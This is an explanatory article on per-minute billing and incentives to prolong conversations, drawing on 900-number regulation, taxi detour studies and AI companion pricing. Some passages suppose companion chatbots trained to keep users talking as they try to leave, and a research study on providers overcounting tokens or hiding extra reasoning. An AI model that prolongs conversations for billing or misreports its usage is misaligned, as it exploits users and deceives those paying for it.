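# Per-minute billing and the incentive for AI companions to prolong conversations

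## Selling conversation by the minute

Per-minute billing means charging a customer for each minute of a conversation or call. From the 1980s American companies sold chat, sexual talk and psychic advice this way over the telephone, and since 2023 some companies have sold conversations with chatbots on the same terms. Charging by the minute gives the seller an incentive to prolong the conversation. A taxi driver who charges by the mile has a similar incentive to take a longer route, but the passenger knows the destination and can check the route on a map, while few people can say in advance how long a good conversation should take.

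Jim Herold, who ran the information lines of the telephone company Pacific Bell, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Calling Up a New Range of Telephone Uses* (1989) that no program would survive unless callers saw value in it, because disappointed callers would not call again. This does limit the incentive to prolong calls, but it works slowly, and only if callers know the price and notice the time passing, and the seller cares whether they come back. Someone who learns the price from next month's telephone bill already owes the money, and a seller who can find new callers through television advertising may do well enough without the old ones. Pacific Bell also capped the price of a 900 call on its California service at $20.

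### AI companions and their users

An AI companion is a chatbot, or a voice or video persona, that a company offers for ongoing personal, emotional or romantic conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risks, similarly defines companions as chatbots designed to engage users emotionally, often in an intimate social role. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says companies market companions as offering friendship, emotional support, romance and "an antidote to loneliness". Companies do not usually market general assistants such as ChatGPT this way, although many people confide in them.

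The number of people who use an AI companion depends on whether using a general chatbot for social or emotional purposes counts. In May 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 American adults whether they had ever used an AI companion app. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 65% never had, 10% had once, 17% had several times, and 8% called themselves frequent users. In the same month Elon University surveyed people who turn to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for social or emotional purposes. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that they make up 27% of American adults who use the internet.

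Fewer people reported social use of the big general chatbots than reported trying a companion app, even though the general chatbots have far larger audiences. The wording may explain this, because Verasight's published question names no apps, so some respondents may have had ChatGPT in mind, and a single try was enough for a yes. The 8% who called themselves frequent users, roughly twenty million American adults, are a better guide to how many people the pricing of companions could affect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some individual companion apps have tens of millions of active users worldwide. None of these figures separates people who pay by the minute from people who pay monthly or not at all.

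### Four ways to charge for the same talk

Under per-minute billing, customers pay more for longer conversations. American Express sold weather forecasts over the telephone for 75 cents a minute in 1989, and CarynAI, a voice chatbot modelled on the influencer Caryn Marjorie, cost a dollar a minute in 2023. Telephone sellers commonly billed any part of a minute as a full minute, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, expressly allowed. A call of four minutes and five seconds therefore cost as much as a five-minute call.

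A subscriber pays one fee for a month or a year, however much they talk. An extra hour of conversation adds computing costs but no revenue during that period, so among customers who pay the same fee, the heaviest talker is the least profitable. Because the seller's income depends on renewals, long conversations benefit it only if they make renewal more likely.

With a prepaid bundle, the customer buys credit, often called tokens or coins, and then spends it on minutes, messages or pictures. The seller is paid before the conversation begins and earns more only when the credit runs out and the customer buys again. Credit also makes the price harder to see, since a user who has spent forty coins in an evening must convert them to money to find out what the evening cost. Telephone sellers had a crude version of the bundle in the minimum charge. A party line called 1-900-USA-SWING charged 67 cents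 a minute with a fifteen-minute minimum, so a caller who hung up after two minutes still owed $10.05.

When a service is free and funded by advertising, advertisers usually pay according to how many people see or click on their advertisements. Longer use makes room for more advertisements, so the seller earns by time much as a per-minute seller does, but the user has no growing bill as a reason to stop. Sellers can also combine ways of charging. In 1989, as many as 120,000 football viewers a night called an ABC line, at 95 cents a call, to vote for a favourite play, and during the call they heard the sportscaster Frank Gifford advertise a $22.95 videotape.

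Each minute also costs the seller money, whatever price it charges. A language model writes its reply in tokens (fragments of words), and each token takes a round of calculation on expensive chips. The model must also process the conversation so far before each reply. Suppose a companion speaks 75 words a minute, or about 100 tokens, over four replies, and processes a history of 5,000 tokens before each one. At illustrative prices of $10 per million tokens written and $1 per million tokens read, the writing costs a tenth of a cent and the reading costs 2 cents. A minute late in a long conversation therefore costs more than an early one, unless the seller trims the history or stores earlier calculations for reuse. Converting the user's speech to text and the reply to sound adds to the cost, and an animated face adds more. By comparison, a telephone worker paid $12 an hour costs 20 cents a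 minute in wages alone.

Companies track use with a few measures that are easy to confuse. A session is one continuous conversation, from the user's first message or connection to the last. Engagement is how much people use a product, whether a company counts minutes, messages or return visits. Retention is the share of users who still use or pay for a service after a stated time, such as thirty days.

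A companion product can attract many visits yet have short sessions or few returning users. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025), a study of traffic to companion websites, found that romantic and sexual sites drew 44% of British visits to companion sites, against 30% worldwide. Yet their users spent less time per session and came back less often than users of companions that mix romance with coaching and personal support. The trade site DatingNews, writing about a 2026 report by the research company Sensor Tower, notes that companion use is rising but dating apps still keep more of their new users. The distinction between session length and retention matters for incentives because a per-minute seller can succeed with long sessions even if users never return, while a subscription seller can succeed with short sessions if users keep coming back.

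### Where the money went in a 900 call

The telephone trade shows how several businesses can come to depend on the length of one conversation. A premium-rate service is a telephone service whose price covers content or conversation as well as carrying the call. American law calls such a service pay-per-call when callers reach it through a 900 number. The trade's wider word is audiotext, which in the usage of the FCC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking and Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2004) takes in information and entertainment sold through other kinds of number too. (The FCC is the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies.)

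Callers to a 900 number paid for its content through their ordinary telephone bill. The seller of the content, called the information provider, designed, priced and advertised the service, according to the FCC's *What Are Pay-Per-Call and Information Services?*. Between the information provider and the long-distance carrier there was often a service bureau, a company that ran the lines and answering equipment. The Federal Election Commission's *Advisory Opinion 1991-20* (1991), a ruling on political fundraising by 900 number, traces the caller's payment from one company to the next. The local telephone company bought the debt from the carrier, AT&T, and collected it from the caller. AT&T subtracted its charges and sent the remainder to the service bureau, which subtracted its own fees and passed on the rest. In 1989 AT&T charged 30 cents for the first minute and 25 cents for each later one,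 plus about 10% of the caller's payment for billing. On a ten-minute call at $2 a minute, the caller paid $20. AT&T kept $2.55 for carrying the call and $2 for billing it, leaving $15.45 for the service bureau and the information provider.

All of these companies earned more from a longer call. Nemeroff, writing as AT&T's lawyer in *Advisory Opinion Request* (1990), confirmed that the billing fee was usually a tenth of what callers paid, so AT&T's income from both carriage and billing rose with the length of the call. Call Interactive, which described itself as the largest full-service bureau in the business, told the election commission in its own *Advisory Opinion Request* (1990) that it measured its call revenues by per-minute rates. But only the information provider decided what the caller heard, so if anyone stretched a conversation, it was the provider or the people it hired to talk.

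The information provider also bore the loss when a caller refused to pay. AT&T charged the disputed amount back to the service bureau, which charged it to the information provider. This gave the provider a reason not to anger callers with enormous bills, but it seems to have been a weak one, since Call Interactive put refused charges at between 0.5% and 2% of calls. Call Interactive's customers included television networks and consumer-goods companies running polls and sweepstakes, so the rate on lines that sold live talk may have been higher.

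Call Interactive sold one safeguard, an optional message telling callers that they had reached the permitted number of calls from their telephone. The company designed it partly to discourage overuse by children. But the message was triggered by the number of calls, so a single very long call would not set it off. The FEC also recorded that it did not prevent callers from calling and paying again.

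### Hidden price, prolonged call, freely chosen length

A twenty-minute call at $2 a minute costs $40, but the bill alone does not show why the call lasted twenty minutes. Perhaps the advertisement left out the rate, so the price was hidden and the caller thought the call was cheap. Perhaps the caller knew the rate, but the worker had orders to keep people talking and prolonged the call by holding back the answer until the eighteenth minute. Or perhaps the caller knew the rate, got the answer at once and freely chose to stay because the talk was worth $2 a minute to her. People complaining about premium-rate lines often do not distinguish between these cases, and one call can easily involve both a hidden price and deliberate prolonging.

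Hidden prices and prolonged calls need different remedies. Disclosure addresses the first but does much less about the second, as the American rules for 900 numbers illustrate. Under the FTC staff guide to those rules, an advertisement must state the price per minute, and also the maximum charge if the length of the program is known beforehand. An advertisement for a ten-minute recording at $2.95 a minute must therefore state a charge of $29.50. Live conversation is exempt from stating a maximum because nobody knows when it will end. A caller to a live line can know the exact rate and still have no idea what the bill will be, and the person on the other end can increase the bill by prolonging the call.

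Limiting a call's length or cost, or changing how the talker earns money, works against prolonged calls. Either remedy has a drawback when the customer freely chose the length, because a cut-off then takes away something they knowingly wanted to buy. One may still worry about the welfare of a lonely customer who spends the rent on talk, but that is not evidence that the seller cheated.

Each case, from the psychic lines of the 1990s to present-day companion apps, can be judged by whether the seller hid the price, the seller prolonged the conversation, or the customer freely chose its length. The number of minutes alone is not enough to tell which happened. Evidence of a hidden price can be found in advertisements, opening messages and bills. Evidence of prolonging can be found in scripts, quotas, pay schemes and recordings. For a chatbot, it can be found in what its makers trained it to achieve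 and how it replies when a user tries to leave. The ideal comparison would have the same customer talk to two partners, one who earns by the minute and one who gains nothing from a longer talk, and measure how much sooner the conversation with the second partner ended.

Prolonging a conversation is sometimes hard to distinguish from being good company. A follow-up question can show interest or simply lengthen a billed call, and a company that keeps the workers or chatbot replies that produce the longest calls will get both kinds. Timing helps to tell them apart, since a question in the middle of a story is ordinary conversation, while the same question just after the user has said good night is more suspect. User surveys make it likely that a good deal of companion talk lasts because people want it to. In a survey of 404 regular companion users that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*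 reproduces, enjoyment and curiosity were the most common reasons for continuing. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 38% of the social users said they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer talk to an AI. These answers don't rule out prolonging, however, because someone whom a skilled talker has kept in a conversation may also say, truthfully, that it was enjoyable.

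## What a seller gains from one more minute

How much a seller wants a conversation to continue depends on what one more minute, the marginal minute, earns and costs the seller. Let p be the price the customer pays for that minute. Let c be its running cost, which is mainly computing for a chatbot, and wages and line charges for a telephone service. Let a be what advertisers pay for the minute, if the service has advertising, and let R be the minute's effect on the seller's future income.

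R is the hardest term to estimate. It equals the change in the chance that the customer returns, multiplied by the profit the seller would make if she did. R is positive if the customer enjoys the extra minute, and negative if it bores her or pushes her bill past what she expected.

| Way of charging | Gain from one more minute | Five extra minutes, before R |
|---|---|---|
| Per-minute billing | p − c + R | $4.50 |
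| Flat subscription | −c + R | −$0.50 |
| Prepaid bundle, credit remaining | −c + R | −$0.50 |
| Advertising | a − c + R | 5a − $0.50 |

The last column shows a session that grows from 10 minutes to 15, with a price of $1.00 a minute and an assumed running cost of $0.10 a minute. The per-minute seller collects an extra $5.00, spends an extra $0.50 and is $4.50 better off as soon as the session ends. If the customer's future calls are worth $50 in profit, the longer session is still more profitable unless it lowers her chance of returning by more than nine percentage points.

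The subscription seller spends the same $0.50 and collects nothing for it. If a renewal is worth $10, the seller recovers the money only if the longer session raises the chance of renewal by five percentage points. One memorable conversation might do that, but a habit of long conversations is unlikely to pay for itself. Five extra minutes every day for a month cost $15, more than the renewal is worth even if it becomes certain.

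When a customer prepays for a bundle of minutes, each minute she uses costs the seller money but also brings her next purchase closer. Suppose $10 buys 20 minutes. The seller already has the $10, so it saves money if she forgets her remaining credit. But if half of all customers buy again when their credit runs out, using up 20 minutes leads to an average of $5 in new sales, or 25 cents a minute, which is more than the minute costs. The gain is smaller if the customer would have used the credit next week anyway, because a longer talk tonight then only brings the sale forward. The seller has the strongest incentive to prolong a conversation just before the credit runs out, when a customer who is still talking must pay to finish.

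### The running cost in 2026

Many voice services now cost less than ten cents a minute. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) sets a price of 5 cents a minute for the model that listens and speaks, and developers pay separately for any text model that does the reasoning behind it. LiveKit's *Plans designed to scale with your projects*, the price list of a company that hosts voice agents, estimates 4.79 cents a minute for a complete sample agent: 3 cents for hosting, the telephone connection and monitoring; 1.65 cents for converting speech to text and text to speech; and 0.14 cents for the language model. On the same list, models that handle speech directly range from 1.8 cents a minute for Google's Gemini 3.8 Live to 8 cents for Grok Voice 3.0.

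If a minute costs 5 cents to provide, a seller charging a dollar a minute keeps 95 cents. Over the five extra minutes in the example, the per-minute seller gains $4.75 and the subscription seller loses $0.25. A rise of 2.5 percentage points in the chance of renewal would recover that loss. The telephone trade had thinner margins. On the $2-a-minute call described earlier, each later minute cost the information provider 25 cents for carriage, 20 cents for billing and about 20 cents for the worker. That left about $1.35, or two-thirds of the price, before the service bureau took its fee. Where sellers bill part of a minute as a whole one, the first five seconds of a new minute at the dollar rate earn the full dollar and cost less than half a cent.

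Typed chat changes the subscription seller's position more than the per-minute seller's. It needs no speech processing, and LiveKit lists several language models at around a tenth of a cent a minute. At that price, five extra minutes a day cost 15 cents a month, and a rise of only 1.5 percentage points in the chance of renewal covers that. So the argument that subscription sellers want short conversations is fairly good for voice but weak for text. With advertising, a voice companion that costs 5 cents a minute must earn $3 an hour to cover its running cost, while an hour with one of the cheaper text models costs about 6 cents.

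The companies that supply the models may also have an interest in long conversations. xAI, which makes the Grok models, bills developers for voice by the duration of the audio, with a maximum of 120 minutes per session. A supplier that bills this way earns more from a longer conversation even when the companion company charges its users a flat fee. AT&T had the same interest in 900 calls but no control over what callers heard. An AI supplier trains the model that speaks to the user, although the companion company's instructions and training also shape what the model says.

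### Customers who watch the meter

A customer who knows that each minute costs a dollar has a reason to stop that a subscriber lacks. Prelec and Loewenstein argued in *The Red and the Black* (1998) that people often feel an immediate "pain of paying" that reduces their pleasure in what they buy. In their example, a ticking taxi meter makes the ride less enjoyable. A seller that bills by the minute may therefore lose minutes that users would have enjoyed if they had already paid for them.

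Many people avoid metered pricing when they can. In *The Demand for Local Telephone Service*, Train, McFadden and Ben-Akiva (1987) modelled American households' choice between flat-rate and measured telephone service, together with the number and length of their calls. They found a general preference for flat rates. Prelec and Loewenstein asked people about services such as public transport, health clubs and long-distance calls, and on average 52% preferred a flat rate and 28% paying by use.

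This preference often costs people money. *Managing Your Customer's Tariff Choice* (Lambrecht and Skiera, 2014) examined the bills of 10,882 customers of a European internet provider, who could choose between two tariffs with a data allowance and one with unlimited use. Over three months, 28% of the flat-rate customers would have paid less on another tariff, and most of those who overpaid spent at least twice what they needed to. Some had wanted protection from a varying bill and some had overestimated their use, but others enjoyed the service more without a meter. The paper also cites a 2002 telephone study with the opposite pattern, in which 62–67% of customers wrongly chose measured service and only 6–12% wrongly chose the flat rate.

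Their most relevant finding for a per-minute seller is that customers who had underestimated their use, and so overpaid on a tariff that was too small, left the provider each month at rates 340% to 1,040% higher than customers who had chosen the cheapest tariff. Customers who overpaid on the flat rate were not significantly more likely to leave. The extra profit from the underestimators was short-lived because so many of them left. An unexpected bill can thus make R very negative, though the underestimators may also have differed from other customers in other ways.

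People can resent metered billing even when it saves them money. Slides from the University of Minnesota repeat a story from Kara Swisher's 1998 book about the internet company AOL. A member complained to Steve Case, AOL's head, that the company was cheating her by charging by the hour. Case checked her use and found that she would pay more under the flat rate of $19.95, but she still insisted that AOL was cheating her.

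Like the risk of losing disappointed callers, all this restrains only a seller who needs customers to return, and only if they notice the cost in time. Tokens and coins weaken the restraint. *The pains and pleasures of pricing*, an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on this research, describes them as "buffer currencies" that ease the pain of paying. It also reports that business students in an auction for basketball tickets bid an average of $29 when they expected to pay cash and $61 when they expected to pay by credit card. In a second auction, for a restaurant dinner, card bids were higher only among students who had to identify themselves by digits from their credit cards. How people pay seems to affect how much they spend, but the size of the effect varies.

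### What taxi drivers do with a meter

Taxis offer the best evidence on whether sellers act on this incentive, because a researcher can measure a detour. In *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas 2013), five undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides on 16 routes in Athens. They set off for the same destination in groups of three. One gave the destination in Greek and said no more, another added that he did not know the city, and the third said the same as the second, but in English. A foreigner would presumably not know the streets or the Greek fare system.

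The drivers had a financial interest in driving further. In an earlier version of the study, covering 174 of the rides, Balafoutas and colleagues calculated that a minute on a detour earned a driver about €0.37 after fuel, compared with €0.16 for a minute in a traffic jam. Drivers who leased their taxis paid a fixed sum of about €35 a shift and kept any extra income. The researchers hid a satellite logger on each passenger to compare each route with the shortest one and each fare with the correct one.

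Passengers who said they did not know the city got detours about twice as long, on average, as locals did. Drivers also overcharged about one in five foreigners, for example by adding false surcharges, compared with about one in twenty other passengers. The drivers who cheated chose the method each passenger was least able to detect. Most drivers were honest, and in the earlier version the average detour was 1 km on a ride of 12.9 km.

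Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter's *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, a second Athens experiment, tested how drivers treat passengers who have less reason to mind the fare. According to Quartz, researchers took 400 rides and on half of them told the driver that an employer would reimburse them. Those passengers were 17% more likely to pay too much, and their fares were 7% higher. The drivers added false charges rather than taking longer routes, so the experiment is evidence about overcharging more than about prolonging. A child calling a premium-rate line on a parent's telephone is in a similar position, since the parent will pay.

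In Athens the researchers varied what passengers seemed to know, but all of the drivers earned by the meter. *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, 2019) allows a comparison between metered and fixed fares in New York. It matches 90,431 pairs of taxi and Uber trips that started and ended in the same places within 15 minutes of each other. The benchmark is short trips within Manhattan, where drivers gain little from a detour. On metered airport trips, mostly to or from LaGuardia, taxis drove 8% further relative to Uber than they did on the benchmark trips. This adds about $2 to the fare for an average trip of ten miles. Between Manhattan and JFK airport, where taxis charged a fixed $52, the excess was 0.9%, and it shrank further after adjusting for differences between individual Uber drivers.

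Better navigation by Uber does not explain this well, since it should have helped at least as much on the longer JFK trips. Saving time does not explain it either, because the taxi drivers' longest route from midtown to LaGuardia took 5% more time on average than the middle route, and the drivers who knew the journey best were the most likely to take a slow detour. One of the study's authors worked for Uber, which also supplied data and so had an interest in the result. But that interest alone can hardly explain the contrast between metered and fixed taxi fares, which is the closest available evidence of what happens when a meter is switched off.

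Uber also metered its fares, even to JFK, but its drivers showed little sign of detouring there. Passengers could follow the route on a screen, and they rated 73.5% of rides. Uber adjusted the fare on one ride in 170, most often because of an inefficient route, while taxi passengers complained about one ride in 6,356. Easy checks and refunds can evidently restrain a metered seller, but they may not be enough when the price rises. The published version, *Do digital platforms reduce moral hazard?* (2021), found that Uber drivers also took long routes to and from airports when surge pricing raised their fares.

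The taxi drivers' restraint in Manhattan suggests another limit on prolonging. When new passengers are easy to find, a driver who takes a detour loses time on the next fare. Similarly, a telephone worker who prolongs a call loses time with the next caller, so the seller gains only when no one is waiting. But a chatbot can talk to many people at once as long as its owner rents enough computing, so one user's long conversation rarely displaces anyone else's.

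*Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (2020), also about taxi drivers, found that some drivers almost never detour, while those who take longer detours also take them more often. Cultural attitudes plausibly account for some of the difference. Because drivers differ, a passenger has a fair chance of getting an honest one. But a companion company usually runs the same few models for all its users, so training its chatbot to prolong conversations can affect all of them.

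### A model of addictive platforms

The formulas so far treat the service as fixed, but a seller can also redesign it so that people stay longer. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) presents an economic model of that choice. Each platform first decides how addictive to make its service. A consumer sees this, decides which platforms to join, and then divides her time among them. Each platform is free to use and, like a service with advertising, earns more the longer she spends on it.

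Ichihashi and Kim call a service more addictive if it is worth less to the consumer overall but each further minute on it is worth more to her. One function that fits this definition is 1 − e^−(t − d), where t is the time she spends and d is the addictiveness. With d at zero, one unit of time gives her a benefit of 0.63, and further time adds to it at a rate of 0.37. If the platform raises d to 0.5, the same time gives her only 0.39, but further time adds to it at a rate of 0.61. Habit could produce this pattern if past use means that she needs more use to feel the same satisfaction.

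In the model, a platform can only be so addictive before the consumer refuses to join. Competition makes refusing easier, which pushes addictiveness down, but it also gives each platform a reason to take time from its rivals, which pushes addictiveness up. When the consumer has little time to spare, the second effect can be larger, and more competition then leaves her worse off. Capping her time on the platforms can help her in that case, because it reduces what a platform gains by being more addictive.

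Ichihashi and Kim also find that platforms choose zero addictiveness when their only income is a price unrelated to time. This favours flat subscriptions, but the model leaves out renewals, which are most of what R stands for. A subscription seller whose users renew out of habit could still profit from making the service addictive. The model also assumes that the consumer knows how addictive each service is before she joins, which someone downloading a companion app is unlikely to know. Even in the model, a flat price is not always better for her. Platforms that compete for attention must sometimes offer her more to join, because the rival services she could use instead are so absorbing.

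The model does not cover per-minute billing, under which longer use earns the seller more but also costs the user more. It also does not describe how the company passes its interest in long use on to whoever does the talking. A telephone company can pay its workers by the length of their calls, while a companion company has to act through the chatbot's training and instructions.

### Billing by the token

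A customer who pays by the minute can check the bill against a clock, but developers who rent a language model usually pay by the token and cannot easily check the count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows how a provider could exploit this. A model can split the same word into tokens in more than one way. If it writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the provider can report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

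The provider's profit is the price of the tokens it reports, minus the cost of generating the real ones and the cost of working out a believable false count. A provider that invents a token therefore earns the full price at almost no cost, while one that lengthens a reply must pay to generate the extra text. Artola Velasco and colleagues considered making providers reveal the probabilities the model gave each possible next token, so that customers could spot an implausible split of the text into tokens. They proved that finding the longest plausible split is too hard to do efficiently in general. But when they tried a simple shortcut on models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, it still found splits that earned more than the search cost.

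This shows that providers have the incentive and means to overcount, but not that any provider has done so. Artola Velasco and colleagues also cite 2025 work on two related tricks: adding tokens to reasoning hidden from the customer, and charging for an expensive model while running a cheaper one. They propose charging by the character, which the customer can count. A provider would then gain nothing by splitting "Damascus" into four tokens, though it would still earn more from a longer reply.

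## The 900-number rule of 1993 and the abuses behind it

A caller to a 900 number could time the call, but many people did not know what a minute cost. In a survey of 802 Tennessee consumers, published by the state's attorney general in 1991, about a quarter of households had called a 900 number. Of the respondents, 5.5% thought such calls were free, like calls to 800 numbers, and another 14.3% did not know the price.

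The FTC's *Comment of the Staff of the Bureaus of Economics and Consumer Protection* (1991), written to advise the FCC on rules for the trade, describes how quickly 900 numbers had grown. By an industry association's count, the number of information providers had risen from 233 in 1988 to about 14,000. In 1990 callers made roughly a billion calls to 900 numbers and similar local services and paid about $1 billion for them, an average of only a dollar a call. They voted in television polls, checked sports results and share prices, and listened to recorded jokes and prayers. An appeal for Christmas toys that November drew 4.7 million calls and took in almost $19 million, with calls lasting two minutes on average at $2 a minute. The staff considered most 900 numbers legitimate and useful, so the abuses came from part of the trade.

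### Complaints and lawsuits

The FTC had received complaints about more than 500 numbers, and its staff analysed a sample of 126. They could not tell what 48 had sold, because telephone bills often listed the number without naming the seller or the service. Another 38 were talk or information lines, where the most common specific complaint was that children had called without permission. Seventeen numbers drew complaints about prizes, 11 about false promises of credit, and 10 about false promises of jobs.

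No complaint category covered callers whom a worker had kept talking. This is only weak evidence that workers rarely prolonged calls, because most people with a problem never write to a regulator, and someone who spent half an hour on a line without knowing it cost $2 a minute would probably complain about the price. But the lack of such a category helps explain why the rules that followed dealt mainly with prices, false promises and children.

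Between July 1990 and February 1991 the FTC brought four lawsuits over 900 numbers. It accused Transworld Courier Service and Starlink of selling outdated or useless information about job openings without telling callers what the call would cost. The Transworld defendants agreed to pay $1 million to compensate consumers. The other two lawsuits, against First Capital Financial and Interactive Communications Technology, concerned "gold" and "platinum" credit cards that supposedly resembled a Visa or MasterCard. According to the FTC, customers could use the cards only to buy goods from the sellers' own catalogues.

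Callers to the job lines did not know what they were paying, so disclosing the price could have helped them. But they would still have had to pay to hear the information before learning that it was worthless. The FTC staff therefore wanted continued prosecutions and an easier way to dispute charges. They also wanted callers to know the full cost of a recording in advance.

The FTC also issued complaints against Phone Programs, Teleline and Audio Communications, which ran telephone story lines for children. It alleged that they induced children to call and run up charges without giving parents a reasonable way to control the spending. Teleline and Audio Communications settled and agreed to forgive charges for a child's unauthorised calls once. FTC staff doubted that price announcements would do much for young children, who cannot be expected to understand them or act on them responsibly.

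Customers disputed 900 charges far more often than other telephone charges. Southwestern Bell, a regional telephone company, told the FCC that customers contested about 20% of the money it billed for 900 services, compared with 1% for long-distance calls. The industry's trade association reported a rate below 1% on lines with many repeat callers, such as those for legal advice and sports results. This fits the idea that sellers treat customers better when they need them to return, though satisfied callers are also more likely to call again.

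### The FCC's rules of 1991

The FCC acted before Congress did, but it had power only over the telephone companies, so it controlled sellers by restricting which calls the companies could carry. The Los Angeles Times' *FCC Fashions Rules to Curb 900-Call Abuses* describes the rules the FCC issued in 1991. A service that charged more than $2 a call had to begin with a free preamble that stated the price, the product and the seller, and then let the caller hang up without paying. Telephone companies could no longer carry services that encouraged children to hold the phone near a television so that tones in the advertisement would dial the number. The companies also had to block 900 numbers for customers who asked, at first without charge, where this was technically possible.

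The FCC also barred telephone companies from disconnecting customers who did not pay for 900 calls. In 1989, seven states still allowed local companies to do this, so a customer who refused to pay for a $60 call could lose her telephone service. The ban made it easier to refuse, and because information providers bore the loss, they had more reason to avoid bills that would anger their callers.

Pacific Bell had used preambles in California since 1989. In December 1990, 12.7% of callers to its live programs hung up during the preamble, compared with 6.5% of callers to its recorded programs. The company had to adjust the bill for 10.2% of calls to its local 976 lines in December 1988, before preambles began, and for 8.0% two years later. This small improvement may have had other causes, because Pacific Bell introduced other safeguards at the same time and callers were getting used to the service.

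The FTC staff used these figures to estimate whether preambles were worth their cost nationally. If 10% of callers hung up, they would avoid about $100 million a year in unwanted charges. An 18-second preamble would cost 12 to 18 cents on each call that ended during the message and about 9 cents on each that continued, or $93–99 million for a billion calls. The two totals are almost equal, but the cost excludes the time callers spend listening to a price they already know, and the benefit excludes the savings from fewer disputed bills. Some callers may also have hung up because they were impatient with the message.

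### A call under the 1993 rule

The Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act (1992) gave the FTC authority over the sellers, while the FCC continued to regulate the telephone companies. The FTC adopted its rule in July 1993, and it took effect on 1 November.

The 900-number trade had already shrunk before the FTC adopted its rule. The Los Angeles Times' *FTC Adopts Strict Rules for 900 Numbers* (1993) cites an estimate that revenue fell from $880 million in 1991 to $550 million in 1992. The head of the trade association said the regulations had already forced out a "handful of bad actors", but a handful of companies seems unlikely to account for a drop of more than a third unless they were very large. The FTC's rule was not yet in force, so any effect of regulation came from sellers anticipating it or responding to the FCC's rules.

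If a company sells live advice at $2.95 a minute, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Pursuant to the Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act* (1998) requires its television advertisements to show that price beside the telephone number for as long as the number is on the screen. The price must be in characters at least half as large as the number's, and a voice must normally say it at least once. A radio advertisement must give the price immediately after it first gives the number. Advertisements must also state any minimum charge, so the party line 1-900-USA-SWING would have had to announce its fifteen-minute minimum.

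When a customer dials the number, she first hears the preamble. It names the company, describes the service, repeats the price and any minimum charge, and says that anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission. It also says that charges begin three seconds after a signal, which can be a beep, a chime or a spoken instruction such as "hang up now", according to the FTC's staff guide. If she hangs up before the three seconds are up, she owes nothing. If she stays on the line, the company can charge her for the conversation but not for the preamble. The company can skip the wait if it asks her to press a key to accept the charge and makes clear that pressing the key means paying.

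Charges must stop when the caller hangs up, apart from the usual rounding up to a full minute. The service cannot bill her more than the preamble stated. Her telephone bill must list the call separately from ordinary calls and show the type of service, amount charged, date, time and length. It must also give a local or toll-free number for questions, which addresses a problem the staff found in 1991, when many customers could not find out who had charged them.

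The FTC weakened some of these protections before it adopted the rule. Its proposal, published in the *Federal Register* in March 1993, would have given callers five seconds to hang up and required advertisements to show the price as large as the telephone number.

A service that can never cost more than $2 needs no preamble, though its advertisements must still state the price. The FTC reasoned that a very cheap service might not be worth offering if the seller had to provide a free message with every call. The staff guide's example is a line that charges 50 cents a minute and disconnects the caller after four minutes. This exemption is the only provision that rewards sellers for keeping calls short. Calls that only transmit data between machines also need no preamble.

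Sellers can also let regular callers skip the preamble, except during the 30 days after a price increase or a change in the service. This spares them a message they already know, but it means the people who call most often aren't reminded of the price.

Other provisions deal with particular kinds of deception:

- A company that advertises a sweepstake must state the odds of winning, or what determines them, and tell people how to enter without paying for a call.
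- A private line that gives information about a federal program must say that the government has not approved it.
- Sellers cannot use 800 numbers to lead callers to a pay-per-call service.
- Advertisements cannot play tones that dial a 900 number automatically.
- Yellow-pages directories and similar annual publications that never print prices can instead warn of a "substantial charge".

A seller that breaks the rule cannot bill for the call and must refund customers who have already paid. A service bureau is also liable if it knew, or should have known, that a client was breaking the rule. The staff guide says many complaints about a program, or a high rate of disputed bills, should alert the bureau. Congress also let state attorneys general sue sellers in federal court, so enforcement did not depend on the FTC alone.

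### Children, disputed bills and blocking

The rule bans sellers from directing pay-per-call services at children under 12 unless the service is genuinely educational. A homework help line could qualify, but a line on which a cartoon character recites a few facts would not. The Los Angeles Times expected the ban to end the Santa Claus lines that appeared every December. Sellers can still direct services at older children, but their advertisements must say that callers under 18 need a parent's permission.

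The parental-permission notice helps only if the child obeys it. Under the FTC staff guide, a parent cannot claim a billing error just because a child called without permission, although some state laws may excuse the charge once. Blocking is therefore more reliable. By 1993 the FCC required telephone companies to block 900 numbers when a customer asked. Blocking prevents further calls but does not remove charges for earlier ones, and its simplest form also cuts off useful 900-number services.

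A customer who finds an error has 60 days from the first bill that shows it to report it. The company responsible for billing must acknowledge the complaint within 40 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until the complaint is resolved, she need not pay the disputed amount, and nobody may try to collect it or report her to a credit agency for withholding it. A company that breaks these procedures forfeits up to $50 of each disputed charge, even if the charge was correct.

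The list of billing errors includes calls billed for longer than they lasted, prices above those advertised, and services the seller misrepresented. It does not include simple dissatisfaction with the quality of the service. So a caller could dispute the number of minutes on her bill, but would have had difficulty disputing ten minutes of small talk from the person she had called for advice, unless the seller had promised something different.

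### The exemption for live conversation

In the 1992 Act, Congress said that advertisers' duty to be accurate should include "duration-of-call information". The FTC implemented this by requiring sellers to state a maximum charge for recordings of known length, but not for live talk. At $2.95 a minute, the seller of a ten-minute recording must state $29.50 in both the advertisement and the preamble, while a seller of live talk has to state only the rate.

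If the seller stretches a recording to 15 minutes, it must announce a total of $44.25 and cannot collect more than that, so callers see the cost of the padding before they pay for it. But when a worker stretches a live conversation from 10 minutes to 40, the bill rises from $29.50 to $118 and the announcement stays the same. The ban on charging more than the preamble stated does not help, because the preamble to a live call gives only a rate.

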